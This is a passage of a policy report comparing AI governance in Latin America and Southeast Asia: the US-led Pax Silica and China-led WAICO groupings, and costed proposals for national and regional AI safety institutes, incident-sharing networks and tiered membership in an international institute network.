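Brazil's government wants a general AI law and likes to work through large international bodies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted his country to technology companies as a place with few AI rules, and has kept it out of the Ibero-American alliance. The contrast is mainly between the two governments, since members of Argentina's Congress have proposed bills on the European model. The countries' laws also differ less than their leaders' speeches, because Brazil's bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies and neither country has a general AI law in force.

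Milei's approach to regulation is defensible. Argentina has no frontier developer and a modest market, so a foreign company could respond to strict rules by leaving, and investment in data centres might go elsewhere. This argument does not rule out an AI safety institute, which usually has no regulatory powers. The Trump administration rejects UN governance of AI while keeping its institute in NAAIMES. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that American officials still discuss AI with allies, even though they oppose working with international governing bodies on frameworks for it. Argentina could take the same position and build an institute, drawing staff from the researchers in Buenos Aires.

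Levy Daniel warned that new administrations might ignore the principles their predecessors had adopted. The clearest Latin American example of a reversal, which did not involve AI, came when Milei took office in Argentina in December 2023 and declined to join BRICS, the bloc led by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Argentina had been due to join the next month. Reversals on AI are harder to attribute to elections, since Argentina's shift on regional AI agreements happened entirely under Milei.

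Chile is a better test. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced the country's AI bill and celebrated the launch of Latam-GPT in February 2026. José Antonio Kast succeeded him in March. Chile and the United States signed a declaration on minerals immediately after the inauguration, according to DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026). That suggests a quick turn towards Washington in trade. There is no public sign so far that Kast has dropped an AI commitment.

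A small country's plans can evidently fail because of another country's election. The best-documented interruption came when the Trump administration closed USAID after the agency had offered money for AI safety work in partner countries.

### American and Chinese groupings

The United States and China have each set up their own grouping. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Singapore was one of seven countries that signed its declaration in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

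| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power | United States | China |
| Southeast Asia | Singapore, Philippines | Indonesia, Laos, Brunei, Vietnam |
| Latin America | Argentina, Costa Rica; Chile and Panama unconfirmed | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Caribbean | None known | Dominica |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration, with separate bilateral deals | Agreement creating an intergovernmental organisation |
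| Main subject | Supply chains, investment and AI infrastructure | Cooperation on AI and its global governance |

The available lists of Pax Silica and World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) signatories may be incomplete. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that an American official announced Chile and Panama would sign Pax Silica that week, but The National's list from the same summit includes neither country. For WAICO, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia and Laos among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister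 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The Pax Silica declaration requires little of its members. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but acknowledges criticism that it is unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far. The attraction for a member is usually a separate bilateral project. The Philippines gets an industrial zone on Luzon, which Simanjuntak puts at 4,000 acres and Bean at 40,000. Protesters in Manila have marched against it, partly because they fear that foreign companies will control the country's minerals. Indonesia could take part in a related American shipping project without having joined Pax Silica.

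A second American text deals more directly with AI governance. In June 2026, thirty-five countries signed a statement on "AI opportunity", which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which appears to be the same statement, supports rules that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". That wording is loose enough that a signatory could pass an AI law and present it as pro-innovation.

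WAICO has a more formal structure. It is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), although Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. The agreement refers to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China's announcement doesn't cover what members must pay, how they will vote or whether anyone will test models, so their commitments are hard to judge.

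No state in either region is known to have joined both groupings. Kazakhstan has joined both, so they are compatible at least on paper. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June and still took part in the UN process, where its science minister co-led the Global Dialogue's session on safe AI in July.

Of the six states that hold technical seats, Singapore and the Philippines joined the American grouping, and Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese one. Mexico appears in neither, and Chile's signature is unconfirmed. A regional testing network would therefore include governments from both groupings, but they could still work together. Indonesia and Singapore, for example, both nominate experts to the *International AI Safety Report*.

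Most Southeast Asian governments are trying to avoid choosing between the United States and China. Simanjuntak calls this hedging and notes that Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia made trade agreements with the United States but stayed out of Pax Silica. The two Southeast Asian members, the Philippines and Singapore, had different reasons for joining. In a 2026 survey by the Singaporean research institute ISEAS, 76.8% of Philippine respondents would side with the United States if forced to choose, while 66.3% of Singaporean respondents would side with China. Simanjuntak reads Singapore's signature as a low-commitment way to stay on good terms with a security partner without giving up its trade with China.

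Malaysia's behaviour at the Manila summits in November 2026 was typical of this hedging. It called for closer ASEAN–China cooperation on AI, particularly on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards (The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026)). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also obtained China's agreement to technology transfer and more AI training for Malaysians (The Star's *Malaysia, China agree to AI, tech transfer cooperation, says PM Anwar* (2026)). Yet at the same meetings he warned that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops, and told ASEAN members to keep control of their data (The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026)). So Malaysia wants Chinese help without depending on any foreign supplier. It isn't yet clear whether the training covers how to test models, but if it does,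 it could help staff the planned Malaysian institute.

China and ASEAN have named 2027 their Year of AI cooperation, according to Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026), so China will have more to offer next year. In that article, from a Chinese state-run newspaper, a Chinese scholar invites ASEAN countries to take part in China's work on international AI governance. The existing projects it describes are practical, such as a disease-detection platform on the Vietnamese border and crop monitoring in Laos and Cambodia. Singapore, the region's only member of NAAIMES and also a member of Pax Silica, will chair ASEAN in 2027, so it will help to run a year of Chinese AI projects. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also urged practical cooperation on AI with China at the summit (CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN,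 China* (2026)).

Brazil and Indonesia are the only full members of BRICS from the two regions. Indonesia joined in January 2025. Membership gives both countries a forum without the United States, but it doesn't commit them to China's side on AI. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to BRICS and have also joined the US-led Pax Silica. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance giving the UN the central role. On that point, Brazil and Indonesia are closer to most of the General Assembly than to the groupings led by the United States or China.

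Celso Amorim, President Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, presented BRICS in mid-2026 as a way to keep a balance. The headline of The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* is slightly stronger than his quoted remarks, which were that neither region leads the race and that there are "two poles, the United States and China". He thinks Brazil should take capital and technology from both, and sees Latin America and Europe as natural allies on regulation and AI ethics. Brazil can bargain with its reserves of rare earths, minerals used in chips and batteries, which are the second largest in the world. Lula has offered them to investors from any country that will refine them in Brazil. However, within weeks of Amorim's speech Brazil became a founding member of WAICO, and it has not joined Pax Silica, so it leans towards China at least in its membership of AI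 bodies.

The United States and China may also settle some questions without Southeast Asia or Latin America. In October 2026, American and Chinese officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping the next month, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

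## Proposals for national institutes and regional coordination

Researchers and think tanks have proposed new national institutes, a shared institute or a looser network to give the two regions a larger part in international AI safety work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has proposed opening NAAIMES to more countries by creating different levels of membership. No government appears to have adopted any of these designs. They can be compared on whether they would bring in money, keep trained staff, survive a change of government and give their testers access to models.

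### An institute for Brazil

ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, wrote a proposal for a Brazilian AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO) with support from CEBRI, an international relations think tank. The name includes "opportunities" because ITS Rio thinks existing AI safety institutes concentrate too much on risk, and wants Brazil's to also study how the country could benefit from AI.

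Experts from government, business, universities and civil society would govern AISO together, much as several sectors share control of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. ITS Rio argues that a government with sole control of an institute can quickly reshape it. In February 2025, for example, Britain renamed its institute and put more emphasis on security, while the American institute was under review.

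ITS Rio leaves open whether AISO should belong to the state. An independent centre would be harder for a new minister to take over, but officials would find it hard to take part formally. A government body would avoid that problem but struggle to raise money outside government. Independence could also make it harder to join NAAIMES, which usually requires a government-backed office. ITS Rio wants AISO to work with NAAIMES but doesn't explain how AISO would join.

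AISO would do research, publish guidance and connect Brazilian organisations with each other and with foreign institutes. To save time and money, it would mostly adapt existing tests instead of writing new ones. It would only advise, so it couldn't inspect or fine companies. If Bill 2338 becomes law, AISO could help regulators investigate serious incidents reported to them.

The plan has no budget or staff numbers. ITS Rio lists public, private and mixed funding as options, and one suggestion is to use an existing body such as Inmetro, the national metrology institute. This would probably be the cheapest way to start, and it might also appeal to the development ministry, which treats AI and technical standards as strategic for Brazil's competitiveness, according to Digital Watch's *Brazil links AI and technical standards in competitiveness push*.

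Microsoft paid for part of the AISO report and is a corporate member of CEBRI, as are Google, Amazon Web Services and Huawei. These ties don't show that any company influenced the design, but a body that promotes AI and gives companies a role in its governance would probably suit them better than one that only looks for faults.

The same combination is the plan's main weakness, because an institute that encourages people to use AI may hesitate to publish results that discourage them. ITS Rio answers that no single company or ministry could control an institute that several sectors govern, and that its experts would supply evidence instead of campaigning. That deals with capture by one company, but not with the possibility that the companies and ministries all want AI adopted quickly. Some people ITS Rio consulted preferred a narrower institute that would keep to safety and "red lines" (uses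 of AI that should be off limits).

In March 2025, ITS Rio discussed the AISO proposal with more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government organisations. It also presented AISO as a prototype for other countries in the Global South in its session plan for the 2025 IGF, a yearly UN forum on internet policy. The Brazilian government does not seem to have issued a formal public response.

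Its spending since then has gone mainly to hardware. *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that an August package included R$1 billion for a supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development. That leaves less than R$200 million of the R$2.5 billion for everything else. There are few signs of momentum outside government either. *Takeaways from the São Paulo Seminar on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Pita Costa, Crnko and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion that CEBRI itself convened. Its main recommendations are eight general principles, which do not include a new institute.

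Brazil's lack of a national cybersecurity agency is a discouraging precedent. The government had considered one necessary, but it still didn't exist in October 2026, according to *TCU mantém alerta de alto risco cibernético* (Queiroz, 2026). That month, federal auditors found that none of the 239 organisations they had fully assessed had all the basic security measures in place.

### A shared Latin American institute

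Levy Daniel supports regional AI safety institutes because many countries lack the resources for their own. The only such plan with a detailed budget seems to be AIEONME's *The Andean Protocol* (Cardozo, 2026). Cardozo, an architect, founded the AIEONME think tank in February 2026 in Jujuy, a lithium-mining province of Argentina, so the figures are one new organisation's estimates.

Cardozo calls the proposed institute LATAM-AISI. Its founding members would be Chile, Brazil, Colombia, Uruguay, Costa Rica and four Argentine provinces. The provinces are included because Cardozo doesn't expect President Milei's national government to join. The UN's economic commission for the region, CEPAL, would act as secretariat. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, would host the testers, and the development bank CAF would hold the money. Smaller teams would work in Brazil and the Argentine province of Jujuy.

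The institute would open in 2027 with about 30 staff and an annual budget of $15–25 million, and grow to at least 150 staff and $40–60 million a year by 2032. It would test models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and examine how they behave as agents and how well they persuade people. It would specialise in tests in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. It would have no power over companies, but could charge them for checking whether their models comply with EU rules, though it would then depend on fees from the companies it assesses.

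Cardozo's strongest argument is that testing a model takes far less compute than training one. Meta used about 30.8 million hours on H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Cardozo estimates that running one American evaluator's full set of research tasks takes between dozens and a few hundred H100-hours. Tests of agents that work for days will take more compute than that. A new institute could also use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

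The funding plan is much weaker:

| Source | Amount a year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, from a state-controlled lithium venture | $20 million | Needs about 1.6–2.8% of the state's expected revenue, instead of the 0.2% in the plan |
| Brazil, from its AI plan | $15 million | The plan has at most about $21 million for all oversight and governance through 2028 |
| Three Argentine provinces | $5–8 million | Equals 10–16% of their lithium income in 2025 |
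| Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Costa Rica | $5–8 million | Relies on the Cartagena declaration, which Mexico did not join |
| CAF and the Inter-American Development Bank | $10–15 million | Needs approval from both banks |
| European and British grants | $5–10 million | Would need renewing |
| **Total** | **$60–76 million** | Exceeds the planned budget of $40–60 million |

The Chilean figure matters most because Chile is supposed to be the largest contributor. Cardozo expects the lithium venture to bring the state $25–45 billion by 2060, or roughly $0.7–1.3 billion a year if spread evenly over 35 years. A 0.2% share of that is $1.4–2.6 million a year. Over all 35 years, this share would add up to about one year of the institute's budget, although Cardozo writes that 0.2% would cover the whole budget.

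Lithium prices also swing sharply. They roughly doubled between December 2025 and late January 2026, and could fall just as fast. To address this, Cardozo proposes setting the budget in dollars and having the development banks guarantee it. That would protect salaries in a bad year, but the banks would first need governments they could rely on to pay.

The plan is inconsistent about when LATAM-AISI would join NAAIMES, with one part saying by the end of 2026 and another by the end of 2028. The institute has not opened, and there is no public sign that any government has signed up. If the institute does open, CENIA would be an awkward host because of its conflict of interest over Latam-GPT.

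A strong regional organisation would not guarantee an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI safety institute for Africa, an early-warning system, and tests in more than 25 African languages. The African Union already had a continental AI strategy, which Latin America lacks, but no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute at the time.

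### What a shared institute would save

Sharing an institute appeals to small countries because it costs each of them less. If each of ASEAN's eleven members ran its own institute for $10 million a year, the usual estimate for a small one, they would spend $110 million a year in total. One shared institute would cost $10 million, or about $909,000 per member if they split the cost equally.

That is a trivial sum for Indonesia but a large one for Timor-Leste. IAPS suggests that members of NAAIMES might eventually pay according to factors such as the size of their economies. The next table applies that idea to the same $10 million, using rounded 2024 GDP figures. The last column shows what the other members would pay if Indonesia refused and they covered its share.

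| Country | GDP, billions | Share by GDP | Share if Indonesia doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | $1,400 | $3.51 million | 0 |
| Singapore | $550 | $1.38 million | $2.13 million |
| Thailand | $525 | $1.32 million | $2.03 million |
| Vietnam | $475 | $1.19 million | $1.84 million |
| Philippines | $460 | $1.15 million | $1.78 million |
| Malaysia | $420 | $1.05 million | $1.63 million |
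| Myanmar | $75 | $188,000 | $290,000 |
| Cambodia | $46 | $115,000 | $178,000 |
| Laos | $16 | $40,000 | $62,000 |
| Brunei | $15 | $38,000 | $58,000 |
| Timor-Leste | $2 | $5,000 | $8,000 |

Weighting members' contributions by GDP would cut Timor-Leste's bill by more than 99% compared with equal shares, but would make the institute depend on Indonesia, its largest member. If Indonesia stopped paying, everyone else's bill would rise by 54%, compared with 10% if any one member left under equal shares. ASEAN's Secretariat uses equal shares, so governments would also have to depart from their usual practice to adopt a weighted formula.

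The $10 million does not include the native speakers a shared institute would need for each language it tested. If a small team cost $300,000 a year, eight teams would add $2.4 million. Each government would also need someone who could understand the results and take them to the right ministry. At $100,000 per country, that would add another $1.1 million. The total would then be $13.5 million, still about an eighth of the cost of eleven institutes.

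Comparing a shared institute with eleven national ones overstates the savings, because nobody expects Laos or Timor-Leste to build its own. Singapore already has an institute and Malaysia is planning one. A shared institute would cost ASEAN $10 million or more on top of those two, and most of the $100 million saving would not be real. In return for their contributions, the smaller members would get access to testers they could not otherwise afford.

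The host country would gain the most. Its citizens would probably fill many of the posts, and its officials could easily talk to the testers. Members could limit this advantage by appointing a director from another country, keeping the language teams in their own countries and sending results to every government on the same day. One institute, probably with one seat in NAAIMES, would still have to represent eleven governments that disagree about AI.

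### Networks for sharing rules and incidents

Governments might agree on a regional network even if they can't agree on an institute. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) proposes a Latin American network modelled on bodies such as the Pan American Health Organization, the international health agency for the Americas. The network would help governments align their rules, share technical expertise and run joint pilot projects. The proposal is brief and doesn't include a budget, a list of members or a way to join NAAIMES.

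Brookings also recommends national or regional AI safety institutes that would "oversee high-risk systems". This role seems closer to regulation than to the advisory work of most existing institutes, and would need national laws to support it.

The comparison with health is limited because governments broadly agree that they want less disease, while Brazil and Argentina disagree on whether AI needs a general law. To address this, Brookings proposes starting in phases, keeping the standards flexible and involving citizens, so that the network has public support when governments change. That support could make the network harder to abandon, but it would still need funding for staff.

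For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts about cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, with Latin America as the main case. They think binding regional agreements are unlikely soon, and that governments should start with training, incident reports and a common way of classifying risks. None of these requires a country to share compute or sensitive technical details.

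Peru and Bolivia could record AI incidents on the same form, listing the model, language, harm and fix. If a hospital in Lima found that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when patients mix Spanish and Quechua, a Bolivian hospital could then check for the same fault within days. The ministers' planned playbook for disinformation incidents could be a starting point.

Hospitals and companies may prefer to hide such failures, especially if reporting is voluntary. Ebner and colleagues reply that informal cooperation can build the trust and common vocabulary needed for stronger rules later. In Globethics (2026), 30 civil society and academic organisations from ten countries instead asked the Global Dialogue for binding international instruments and independent audits. Binding instruments would produce more reports, but the governments most likely to hide failures are also the least likely to sign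 them.

The same debate is more urgent in Southeast Asia. Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage crises between the two powers but wouldn't protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI. Even if ASEAN could add little because American and Chinese companies hold the models and most of the information about failures, it would still have a reason to act, since the two powers have no particular reason to warn a bank in Jakarta.

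ASEAN could add AI incidents to its computer emergency response team's existing information-sharing platform, name a contact in each country and practise for a few likely emergencies, such as a sudden loss of access to a widely used model or a wave of AI-assisted fraud. These steps would require some staff who understand AI, but no new treaty. They would not give ASEAN the power to demand records from a company.

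In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS suggested that testers of frontier models consult Southeast Asians who know how criminals in the region work, and that companies strengthen safeguards in local languages. Kraprayoon also suggested that Western governments and companies share specialised tools, compute credits, and smaller, cheaper models for defence.

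Foreign companies might have little interest in paying for this. Kraprayoon responds that both sides would benefit, since scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already cost Americans billions of dollars a year. Those losses are a good reason to cooperate on fraud, but a weaker reason to help with welfare software or other problems that stay inside the region, so ASEAN would still need some money of its own.

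### Levels of membership in NAAIMES

IAPS made its proposal before the members' first meeting in November 2024, when they had no formal procedure for admitting anyone. It suggested three levels:

| Level | Who could join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the group |
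| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some resources, observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share information |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects, use some resources | Give expert advice |

Under this scheme Singapore would be a core member. Malaysia and Brazil could apply as associates now, without waiting for an institute to open. CENIA or the Goiás team behind MiJaBench could join a project as observers. A shared regional institute might represent several governments, which IAPS mentions as a way to avoid every country building its own.

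IAPS also wanted a small secretariat, probably staffed by Britain and the United States, with one to three other core members taking turns. A joint fund would help poorer members take part in working groups. Contributions would be voluntary at first and could later follow a formula. Companies and foundations might pay for individual projects if the members published who paid for what.

There is no public sign that NAAIMES has adopted the three levels, the joint fund or the shared secretariat. Britain's role as coordinator resembles another option IAPS listed, a secretariat inside one national institute. Joint testing also matches IAPS's priorities, but the members had already agreed in Seoul that they might do it. Neither similarity is good evidence that the members followed IAPS's advice.

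The levels might have embarrassed some founders. Kenya and Australia had unclear plans for an institute in 2024, so a strict reading could have made them associates. That may be one reason the members have kept their rules informal, though they don't appear to have explained the choice.

For Latin America and most of Southeast Asia, the bigger worry is permanent second-class status. Associates could end up supplying translators and graders while core members choose the models and write the guidance, much as Kenya did the Kiswahili grading in the second joint test. IAPS argues that a larger group with equal rights would find it harder to do advanced work, and that working groups would let countries contribute where they have the most expertise. It also admits that some countries might resent the level they were given. A fair version would need clear criteria for promotion, such as having run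 two joint tests.

### Money, staff, elections and access

| Proposal | Money | Staff | Change of government | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISO | No budget; cheapest inside Inmetro | Short, interesting tasks for outside experts | Safer if independent of ministries | Downloadable models; no plan for unreleased ones |
| LATAM-AISI | Detailed plan, but no known commitments | Fellowships, placements abroad and higher pay | Safer with CEPAL and CAF, but needs Chile | Downloadable models first, then company agreements |
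| Brookings's network | No budget | Shared expertise and training | Depends on continued support from several governments | None planned |
| ASEAN incident arrangements | Probably cheap if they use the existing cyber team | A few specialists | Depends more on consensus than on any one election | Not needed for reports, but companies keep the records |
| IAPS's membership levels | Joint fund for poorer members | Contacts and experience, but no jobs | A seat lasts only if the national team does | Shared tools, but not unreleased models |

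The proposals that are easiest to fund use something a government already pays for. Putting AISO inside Inmetro or adding AI incidents to ASEAN's cyber platform would need a modest addition to an existing budget. LATAM-AISI's first phase would cost more than the usual estimate for a national institute, and several governments would have to agree before it could start. IAPS's joint fund would help a country attend meetings and contribute to projects, but the country would still have to pay for its own institute.

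Only LATAM-AISI has a serious plan for staffing. Cardozo wants to top up public salaries with international money and send staff on placements at northern institutes. There they would learn skills that Latin America can't yet teach on a large scale. The best testers would also meet better-paying employers, so the institute would need permanent posts for them to come back to. ITS Rio suggests giving outside experts quick, technically interesting tasks. This would bring in university researchers at low cost, but an institute couldn't run a long series of tests that way.

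Elections are a problem for all the Latin American plans. Cardozo would make LATAM-AISI a CEPAL programme first and a treaty organisation only after 2033, so that no single government could dissolve it, though a government could still stop paying. If Chile gave up its lithium model, Cardozo would shrink the first phase to $15 million a year and rely more on Brazil and the banks. AISO would be cheapest inside Inmetro, but it would have less protection there than as an independent centre, because a new minister could change its priorities.

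Getting access to unreleased models is the hardest problem, and none of the designs solves it. Any of the proposed institutes could test downloadable models, but IAPS advised against sharing unreleased ones across NAAIMES because the information is sensitive, some members have weaker cybersecurity, and the group can't make companies comply. IAPS thinks companies cooperate with the British and American governments largely because they operate under those governments' laws. Even a core member would therefore have to negotiate its own access.

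Cardozo accepts this and expects LATAM-AISI to spend two or three years earning companies' trust. A narrower request might work sooner. Before releasing a model in Brazil or Vietnam, a company could let a local team spend a few weeks testing the model's safeguards in Portuguese or Vietnamese. The tests would run on the company's own servers, so the team would never hold the model, and the company would learn about weaknesses that its own staff might be unable to find.
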